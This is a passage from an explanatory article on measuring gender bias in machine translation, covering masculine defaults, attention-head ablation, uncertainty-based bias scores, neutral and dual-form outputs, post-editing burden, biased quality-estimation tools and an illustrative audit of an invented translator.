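Across all 20 results, the correlation between masculine share and pair accuracy is −0.05. Without the four TowerPlus results, it is −0.88, so among the other models, those with a weaker masculine default tended to get more pairs right. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for translation systems in general, because there are only five models and each model's results are similar across languages. But TowerPlus is enough to show that a model can become much better at following pronouns while keeping a strong masculine default.

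In Spanish, TowerPlus got 87% of the pairs right but translated 92.8% of the ambiguous people as men. This is close to the hypothetical translator that scores 100% on both measures. Defaulting to one gender and failing to use context are therefore separate faults, and a developer can fix one without fixing the other.

On the natural sentences in *ConGA*, TowerInstruct and mBART also had different error rates, despite almost equally strong masculine defaults. When the English indicated a woman and the Italian marked gender, TowerInstruct wrongly used the masculine in 8 of 112 cases and mBART in 25 of 113. TowerInstruct never wrongly used the feminine for a man, and mBART did so twice. The masculine default correctly predicts that nearly all the errors would be masculine, but it doesn't explain why mBART made three times as many.

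Tests of speech translation give a further reason not to infer one fault from the other. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) used WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT in which gender is stated. Systems that combined speech recognition with Tower+, the model family that includes TowerPlus, showed almost no gap in performance between men and women, or between sentences that fit stereotypes and sentences that defied them. This test alone would not have revealed the masculine default.

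Both faults can occur in the same software. *Watching the Watchers* (2025) found them in quality estimation tools, which grade translations without a human translation for comparison. The tools gave masculine translations higher scores when the source did not reveal gender. When context did reveal it, they chose the wrong form more often for women than for men. Developers use such scores to select training data, so the preference could pass into new translation systems.

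### Switching off attention heads

A model that defaults to masculine forms needs the pronoun only when the correct form is feminine. When the pronoun is "he", the model would get the gender right even if the pronoun had no effect on its output. Manna and colleagues tested this idea inside the translation models.

When a language model produces a word, its attention mechanism brings in information from earlier words. The mechanism is made up of many heads, each of which assigns its own weight to every earlier word. TowerInstruct has 1,024 heads and TowerPlus has 672. A head that gives a large weight to "she" while the model translates "mechanic" might be carrying the information about gender.

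A large weight does not prove this. In the March study, one head's average weight on "she" rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, yet TowerBase got no more pairs right. The weight rose only slightly, to 0.19, in TowerInstruct, which did much better. Manna and colleagues acknowledged that such evidence is only correlational.

The November study therefore intervened in the models. It ranked the attention heads by how much weight they gave the pronoun while the model produced the job title and its article. It then zeroed the output of the top-ranked heads, adding one head at a time up to 20, and compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as *il* and *la*. As a control, it did the same with randomly chosen heads. The experiment covered Italian, French and Spanish, and used only pairs that the unmodified model had translated correctly.

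These are the shares of Italian translations that switched to the wrong gender:

| Model | Heads switched off | "She" sentences that became masculine | "He" sentences that became feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

Switching off random heads hardly changed the probabilities, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. The chosen heads help produce the correct feminine translations, and without them the models often revert to the masculine. French and Spanish showed the same imbalance.

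The job still affects the translation when these heads are off. In GemmaX2's Italian translations, 70% of the "she" sentences about "men's" jobs became masculine, compared with 31% of those about "women's" jobs. The errors seem to reflect the model's associations with the job as well as a general tendency toward the masculine.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of "he" on these models. Information about men could travel through other heads, or reach the translation indirectly through other words, and the ranking wouldn't detect it. The smaller effect in TowerPlus may mean that the model spreads information about gender across more heads. Still, the results fit the idea that better translation models have learned to override a masculine default that they still have.

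### A cue that the system doesn't receive

A default gender can also cause errors in a system that follows every pronoun it receives. Many documents reveal a person's gender in one sentence and mention the person's job in another. Software that translates each sentence separately translates the job without the sentence that reveals the gender, so it falls back on its default.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) measured how often translations had the right gender on MT-GenEval, a test set that includes sentences whose only gender cue is in the preceding sentence. When systems received only the sentence to translate, they got the gender right 47.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67.5% when they also received the surrounding paragraph, and to 72.9% with explicit instructions. Even for sentences that contained the cue, restating the person's gender in the instructions raised accuracy from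 59.2% to 65.2%. Missing cues therefore explain only some of the errors, since systems also make poor use of the cues they have.

(These figures require a translation to contain a word of the correct gender. MT-GenEval's official score only checks for words of the wrong gender, so a system that returns nothing at all scores 100%.)

Suppose a system translates one sentence at a time, matches the gender of any pronoun in the sentence, and otherwise writes the masculine 90% of the time. If the pronoun is in another sentence for 30% of the people in a document, the system will misgender 27% of the women and 3% of the men. Its pair accuracy would still be perfect, because both sentences in a minimal pair contain the pronoun, so Prior Bias would predict these errors better.

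### Uncertainty as a measure of bias

Staliūnaitė and colleagues wanted a single approach that covers both stated and ambiguous gender. They require an unbiased model to prefer the correct form when the source states a person's gender, and to be less certain about its translation when gender is ambiguous than when it is stated.

To test the second condition, they measured how much their 128 sampled translations of each sentence varied. Their main measure is a form of entropy that takes account of similarity. A translation counts as surprising if it has little in common with the other samples, and the entropy *H* is the average surprise. They then calculated what they call relative entropy (a different quantity from the "relative entropy" of information theory):

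Δ*H* = (*H*_stated − *H*_ambiguous) / ½(*H*_stated + *H*_ambiguous)

A negative value means that the model was more uncertain when gender was ambiguous, as the condition requires.

OPUS-MT, a family of free translation models, was most uncertain about the mechanic when the English said "she", with an entropy of 1.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.75 for "he" and 0.74 for "they", which leaves the gender open. It made every mechanic masculine with "he" and with "they", but only 43 of the 128 feminine with "she". The average entropy for the two sentences with stated gender is about 1.20, so Δ*H* is (1.20 − 0.74)/0.97 ≈ 0.47.

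The next table covers all the WinoMT sentences. Each cell gives the accuracy on stated gender, then Δ*H*. "Debiased OPUS-MT" is a version of OPUS-MT in which the researchers tried to remove the link between job words and gender.

| Model | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 68.0%, 0.09 | 64.3%, 0.22 | 45.3%, −0.10 | 48.6%, −0.07 |
| Debiased OPUS-MT | 68.1%, 0.09 | 64.8%, 0.11 | 46.1%, −0.08 | 48.4%, 0.08 |
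| M2M100 | 70.8%, 0.21 | 61.7%, 0.15 | 47.8%, −0.11 | 48.5%, −0.22 |
| TOWER+ | 86.9%, −0.09 | 75.8%, −0.24 | 57.6%, −0.16 | 51.4%, −0.14 |

The values of Δ*H* here come from applying the formula to the published entropies. For TOWER+, the paper's table instead gives plain differences, such as −0.74 in French, which exaggerate its lead over the other models. Under the formula, TOWER+ ranks behind M2M100 in Russian.

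A model's accuracy when gender is stated doesn't determine how it behaves under ambiguity. The first three models were more accurate in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian, but they failed the uncertainty condition in Spanish and French and met it in five of the six Ukrainian and Russian cases. (Accuracy in Russian is hard to interpret because of masculine job titles like *vrach*.) TOWER+ was the most accurate model in every language and always met the condition, so a model can do well on both.

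Debiasing affected Δ*H* and accuracy separately. In French it halved Δ*H* but raised accuracy by only half a point. In Russian accuracy hardly changed, while Δ*H* moved in the wrong direction. The Ukrainian translations of the mechanic sentence show one way this can happen. When the source used "she", debiasing raised the number of translations with a feminine mechanic from 72 to all 128, but it also replaced a masculine skew with a feminine one when the source used "they".

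### Why more uncertainty is not an equal split

TOWER+ (also called TowerPlus) is the model that translated 92.8% of people of unstated gender as men in Spanish. It can meet the uncertainty condition despite this skew because the condition only requires it to be *more* uncertain when gender is ambiguous, by any amount. The 92.8% also comes from translations produced without sampling, and translating this way can turn a modest preference into a large skew.

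Suppose a model always translates gender correctly when a pronoun states it, but translates 98% of people as men when gender is ambiguous. The binary entropy of gender alone is 0 bits when gender is stated and 0.14 bits when it is ambiguous, so Δ*H* is −2, the best possible score. Another model gets stated gender right 90% of the time and splits evenly under ambiguity. Its entropies are 0.47 and 1 bits, so its Δ*H* is −0.72. The second model scores worse despite its even split because Δ*H* also improves with certainty when gender is stated.

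The measure that Staliūnaitė and colleagues prefer also picks up variation unrelated to gender. OPUS-MT's Spanish translations with "he" had an entropy of 0.75 although every mechanic was masculine, so the samples must have differed in other ways. A sentence with "they" may produce more variety simply because a system can interpret the pronoun as singular or plural.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also calculate Gender Entropy, which considers only the noun. For OPUS-MT, its debiased version and M2M100, it was lower in all four languages when gender was ambiguous. In M2M100's Russian translations, for example, the similarity-based entropy rose from 1.83 to 2.29 when gender became ambiguous, while Gender Entropy fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Gender Entropy misses some variation, such as a masculine noun with a feminine verb, but it casts doubt on the idea that these models were more even-handed when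 gender was ambiguous. The paper doesn't report Gender Entropy for TOWER+, so that model's extra uncertainty may or may not concern gender.

A tester can compare a model with an equal split more directly by calculating the masculine share of the same 128 samples.

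## Judging systems that give both forms, a neutral form or a coin flip

A program that flips a fair coin for each ambiguous person would average 50% masculine forms for every job. It would pass an equal-split test but still translate poorly, because readers rarely need a random gender. The equal split is a null baseline for detecting a preference between genders, but the goals for building a system have to be based on what readers need.

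Suppose a text mentions an engineer four times without revealing the engineer's gender. If the program flips a coin at each mention, all four mentions agree in only 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5% of such texts, and in the rest the engineer's gender changes partway through. If the program instead picks the masculine independently at each mention with probability *p*, the chance of agreement is *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴, which is lowest when *p* is one half. A system that picks the masculine 90% of the time is consistent in 66% of such texts.

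A better program would flip a coin once per person and keep the result. Its masculine share would still be 50%, and all mentions of a person would agree. But a reader who sees *la ingeniera* couldn't know that the gender was chosen at random. Scores on test sentences that mention each person only once won't distinguish this program from one that flips at every mention, so testers should add some longer texts and report how often all the mentions of a person agree.

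### Both forms side by side

Google Translate has shown both forms for some queries since December 2018. According to Johnson, the feature started with single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. The first version produced the masculine and feminine translations separately. Johnson (2020) explains in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that the two often differed in more than gender, so the service failed to show both for up to 40% of eligible queries. A newer method translates once, rewrites the result in the other gender and checks that nothing else has changed. In April 2020, Google used it for Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English.

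To evaluate the new method, Johnson counted a translation as biased if it chose a gender that the source didn't specify. By this measure, bias fell by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, and by 95% for Turkish. When the service showed both forms, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

This measure and the equal-split test can rank systems very differently. Here are four imaginary systems, each translating 1,000 ambiguous sentences.

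| System | Translations with one gender only | Masculine share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 1,000 | 100% |
| Coin flip | 1,000 | about 50% |
| Both forms in 900, masculine in the rest | 100 | 100% |
| Neutral in 600, coin flip in the rest | 400 | about 50% |

The coin flip is no better than always using the masculine by Johnson's measure, because it also chooses a gender every time. The third system looks as bad as the first by masculine share alone, but it produces a tenth as many unsupported masculine forms, so a tester should report both columns.

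Showing both forms is harder in longer texts. According to Google's help page, *Get gendered translations*, Google Translate shows both forms for single words in several languages. It does so for short phrases and sentences in fewer languages, and only in a browser. In 2020, Google was still planning to extend the feature to whole documents.

One difficulty with giving both forms is that a document usually mentions several people. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish translations, because each person can be a man or a woman. With *n* ambiguous people there are 2ⁿ versions, so ten people would require 1,024. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, by researchers at Apple and the University of Southern California, describes a model that avoids listing every version. It produces one translation with a choice at each gendered phrase (*el secretario* or *la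 secretaria*, *enojado* or *enojada*, *el jefe* or *la jefa*) and links each choice to a person in the source. Choosing a woman as the secretary then changes both the noun and the adjective for "angry", but not the phrase for the boss.

Scoring such a system means checking whether it offers alternatives when it should. In Spanish, the model offered them for 92% of the test sentences that needed them, and 94% of the sentences for which it offered them did need them. The figures for Russian were 77% and 81%. Both percentages are needed because a system that offered both forms for every sentence, even "she is a boss", would never miss an ambiguous one. The model also linked 92.5% of the Spanish choices to the right person.

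### Asking the user

Another approach is to ask the user about the person's gender. Fairslator, a tool that Michal Měchura started in 2022, works with the output of any translation system. It looks for ambiguities in the source, asks the user to settle them and rewrites the translation to match. It handles translations from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. In *The past and future of Fairslator*, Měchura (2026) calls the current version a proof of concept and describes plans to rebuild it as open-source software at the University of Vienna.

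Asking users for a person's gender works well when they are translating their own biographies, because they know the answer. It helps less with a foreign news report about a doctor, since readers may know nothing about the doctor beyond what the report says. They need an "unknown" option that leads to a neutral translation or to both forms. The tester should check whether the tool prompts users about every ambiguous person, whether any prompts are needless, and whether the masculine and feminine rewrites are equally good. The fifty-fifty baseline still applies to the translations shown when users skip the question.

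### How often systems translate neutrally

A neutral translation avoids guessing the gender without requiring the reader to do anything, but ambiguity rarely leads systems to produce one. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, tested 21 systems from English into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. They used pairs of short dialogues that differed in whether the text revealed the gender of the person an adjective described. In "I'm stubborn", for example, the speaker could be a man or a woman.

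Even when the gender was known, 39% of Spanish translations and 19% of Czech and Icelandic ones were neutral, mostly because some adjectives have the same form for men and women. When "I" or "you" left the gender open, the neutral share changed by no more than three percentage points in any system. A neutral share of 39% can therefore come entirely from vocabulary. To tell whether a system responds to ambiguity, a tester has to subtract the neutral share for similar sentences that state gender from the share for ambiguous sentences.

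Singular "they" had more effect, but only in five systems and only in Czech or Icelandic. Claude 3.5 raised its neutral share in Icelandic from 22% to 40%, mainly by writing forms such as *huglítil(l)*, which combines the feminine and masculine endings. Dawkins and colleagues acknowledge that such forms aren't fully neutral because they cover only two genders. In *FairTranslate*, models almost never gave French job titles an inclusive form, although 806 of the test sentences called for inclusive French.

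Explicit instructions don't always produce neutral translations. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, five open models had to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. They were good at labelling, but often produced a gendered translation after writing "neutral". Detailed guidelines helped, especially with larger models. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

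Neutral wording can also make a translation longer or less natural. The same project paid professional translators to write neutral versions of speeches from the European Parliament. For "pensioners", one Italian translator replaced *i pensionati* with *chi percepisce una pensione* ("those receiving a pension"). A Spanish translator turned "pensioners are in favour" into "there are pensioners who are in favour", which is a weaker claim. The result is even worse when the source states gender, as when "we women" became *las personas de género femenino* ("people of feminine gender"). Measuring how much neutral wording harms a translation would take ratings from readers.

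When three professionals made the same sentence gender-neutral, they used identical wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. Scoring a system's output against one reference translation will therefore penalize many good neutral translations. Labelling each phrase about a person as masculine, feminine or neutral is fairer, and naturalness can be rated separately.

### The work left to people who need feminine forms

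A masculine default leaves some users with more to correct than others. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured this by having 88 people correct Google Translate's output from English. Each set had 250 sentences. Two people edited each translation, one making the person in it a woman and the other a man. Nobody edited the same translation twice.

The times below are totals for 250 sentences.

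| Sentences | Editors | Feminine version | Masculine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | Professionals | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min |
| Italian, ambiguous "I" | Professionals | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min |
| Italian, ambiguous, from Wikipedia | Professionals | 2 h 38 min | 57 min |
| Italian, ambiguous, from Wikipedia | Students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Spanish, ambiguous, from Wikipedia | Professionals | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min |
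| German, ambiguous, from Wikipedia | Professionals | 2 h 12 min | 30 min |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long and required about three times as much editing. Editors had to change 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine, but only 64 to make them masculine. The students were faster because they corrected little besides gender, which makes their results a clearer measure of the bias.

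For 5,629 words of English translated into Italian, a translator who charges by the amount of editing would earn about €203 for the feminine version and €177 for the masculine one, so a customer who needs feminine forms pays 14% more. If the translator charges by the word, both versions cost €177 and the translator isn't paid for the extra editing the feminine version needs.

A coin flip would share this work equally without reducing the total. If each translation were equally likely to be masculine or feminine, editors would have to change about 142 sentences for either version, halfway between 64 and 221. Showing both forms could spare both groups most of the gender corrections.

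The figures come from one translation system, and every sentence required a gendered form, so the difference would be smaller in texts that rarely mention people. Newer systems such as TowerPlus still default strongly to the masculine, so the imbalance has probably persisted, though we would need another timing experiment to measure its current size. Automatic measures are a poor substitute for one, since Savoldi and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between the extra editing for each sentence and the gap between its masculine and feminine BLEU scores.

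### Equal scores for equal translations

The equal-split idea also applies to quality estimation tools, which score translations without comparing them to a human translation. When the source does not state gender and two translations differ only in gender, both are correct and should get the same score.

In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) tested this at WMT 2025, a conference on machine translation. They took the English texts in GAMBIT and added Turkish and Finnish versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then translated the English texts into 11 languages with grammatical gender, once with a masculine worker and once with a feminine one. The three source languages and 11 target languages make 33 language pairs, each with 8,771 texts.

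All ten tools in the analysis scored the masculine and feminine versions differently. The average gap ranged from 3% of a tool's score range for Polyic-3 to 104% for UvA-MT. An average gap can't exceed the range of the scores it comes from, so the published ranges must describe something narrower than individual scores, perhaps averages. The percentages are therefore a poor way to rank the tools. They also ignore which version scored higher, so random variation would increase them even if a tool had no preference.

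The results for individual jobs do show which gender the tools favour. For the ten jobs with the strongest masculine preference, including ships' engineers and plumbers, the average gap was 15% to 18% in favour of the masculine version. The jobs with the strongest feminine preference included models, childcare workers and midwives, but the largest gap in favour of the feminine was only 7%, and the tenth largest was under 1%. The tools thus have the same two faults as many translation systems, in that they generally favour the masculine and associate jobs with genders.

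Some of the differences between languages may come from the test itself. The gaps were larger for several target languages when the source was English, but UvA-MT, which had the largest gap, ran only on English sources, and that alone could explain the difference. Icelandic also had some of the largest gaps, and the published Icelandic example adds *Herra* ("Mr") or *Frú* ("Mrs") before "professor". A tool could reasonably give a lower score for a title that isn't in the source, but this doesn't explain why one title would lower the score more than the other.

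Equal scores don't prove that a tool is fair, because its scores may not depend on gender information at all. In *Watching the Watchers*, the language model Mistral 7B gave both forms nearly equal scores for ambiguous sentences. But when an earlier sentence revealed the person's gender, it still gave the right and wrong forms the same score 85% of the time. Testers therefore need sentences with stated gender here too.

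### From skewed scores to skewed translations

When developers use quality scores to select training data, they keep only translations above a threshold. *Watching the Watchers* applied a typical threshold of 0.8 to matched pairs of Italian translations, scored by a tool called CometKiwi 23 XXL. It kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones. If a collection starts with 80% masculine forms and loses translations at these rates, the masculine share of what remains is

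(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.63) ≈ 83%

A system trained on this collection learns from text with a stronger masculine skew than the original texts had. If its output passes through the same filter and becomes training data for another system, the skew can grow again.

Some systems generate several candidate translations and return the one with the highest score. If the masculine version always scores 0.801 and the feminine 0.800, the average scores are almost equal, but the system returns the masculine every time. A tester should therefore report how often the masculine version scores higher, as well as the average scores. Leaving out ties, an unbiased tool would give each version the higher score in half of the pairs.

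In practice, the effect depends on the tool and the candidates. *Watching the Watchers* used TowerInstruct to produce 50 candidates for each ambiguous sentence and subtracted masculine matches with the reference translations from feminine ones. The result was −45.7 for ordinary translation, −46.8 when CometKiwi 22 chose among the candidates and −43.5 when CometKiwi 23 XXL did. Both changes are small, and CometKiwi 23 XXL, which reduced the skew, is the tool that discarded more feminine translations at the 0.8 threshold. A tool's preference on matched pairs therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect when it chooses among real candidates.

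Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, tried to correct the scores. Their method uses a language model to find clues to gender in the source and to write versions of the translation in other genders. An ordinary quality tool scores every version, and the language model gives the original translation a second score, with instructions to avoid gender bias. The final score is

*w* × (language model's score) + (1 − *w*) × (ordinary score)

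where *w* = *B*/(1 + *B*) and *B* grows with the bias in the ordinary scores. For an ambiguous sentence, *B* is five times the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A gap of 0.02 gives *B* = 0.1 and *w* ≈ 0.09, so the language model's score counts for only 9% of the total. With no gap, the ordinary score stays as it is.

The table compares CometKiwi 22 with and without this correction.

| Test | CometKiwi 22 | With FairQE |
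|---|---|---|
| Feminine score divided by masculine score, average of six languages | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| Neutral score divided by gendered score, Spanish | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Right gender scored higher when stated, Hindi | 55.3% | 74.0% |
| Right gender scored higher when stated, German | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Average correlation with human quality ratings, German | 0.743 | 0.812 |

FairQE removed more than half of the average gap between feminine and masculine scores, and its scores agreed better with human quality ratings. It barely helped neutral Spanish translations, which still scored about 3% lower than gendered ones. With another tool, MetricX 24 L, the ratio between neutral and gendered scores improved from 0.981 to 0.995. A developer who chooses translations by score could still end up with too few neutral ones.

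A simpler remedy for ambiguous sentences is to score the masculine and feminine versions and give each the average of the two scores. This requires software that reliably recognizes ambiguity. If the software mistakenly treated a sentence that calls the person "she" as ambiguous, averaging would remove the penalty for a wrong masculine form.

### A sample audit

The following audit is of Translator X, an invented English-to-Spanish system. The tester chose the equal split as the reference before collecting any translations, and used labour statistics as a second comparison.

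| Part of the audit | Details or result |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous texts | 1,000, with five for each of 200 jobs and one person in each text |
| Checking | Two people approved every text separately |
| Sampling | Public version with default settings, one translation per text, each in a fresh request |
| Counts | 720 masculine, 180 feminine, 60 neutral, 30 with both forms, 10 unlabelled |
| Masculine share | 80% of the 900 translations with one gender (95% interval 75% to 85%) |
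| Skew | 30 percentage points towards the masculine |
| Spread | 0.10, where 0.16 is the maximum for this masculine share |
| Men's average share of the 200 jobs | 54% |
| Neutral share | 6% of ambiguous texts, 5% of sentences with stated gender |
| Consistency | All mentions agreed in 97 of 100 extra texts that mention a person four times |
| "He" sentences | 188 right, 2 wrong, 10 neutral |
| "She" sentences | 164 right, 26 wrong, 10 neutral |
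| Pairs with both genders right | 156 of 200 |

The interval comes from resampling the 200 jobs. Labelling the ten remaining outputs would leave the masculine share between 79% and 80%. The maximum spread is 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), which a system would reach if it used only one gender for each job.

The audit gives no accuracy for the ambiguous texts, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain why such a figure means little. WinoMT's answer key marks a neutral form as correct for most of its ambiguous sentences, but the target languages they tested rarely use one for people. The translation model OPUS-MT therefore got only 34% in Spanish. Models scored better in Russian because the labelling software wrongly classed some masculine job titles as neutral.

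Showing both forms in those 900 cases would help readers more than producing 450 masculine and 450 feminine translations, and the audit does not imply that developers should aim for that split. If developers did this, the audit would need to check whether the system still gives a single form when the source states gender.

The tester could write this conclusion: "Translator X strongly favours masculine forms in Spanish when the English does not state a person's gender. This holds on average across jobs like the 200 we tested, but the strength of the preference varies by job. We found a skew of 30 points, whereas matching the workforce would produce a skew of only 4. The system rarely shows both forms, and it uses neutral wording about as often when gender is stated as when it is ambiguous. When the English states gender, the system gets it wrong in 13% of sentences about women and 1% of those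 about men. We did not test why it prefers the masculine, and the results apply only to this version and language pair."
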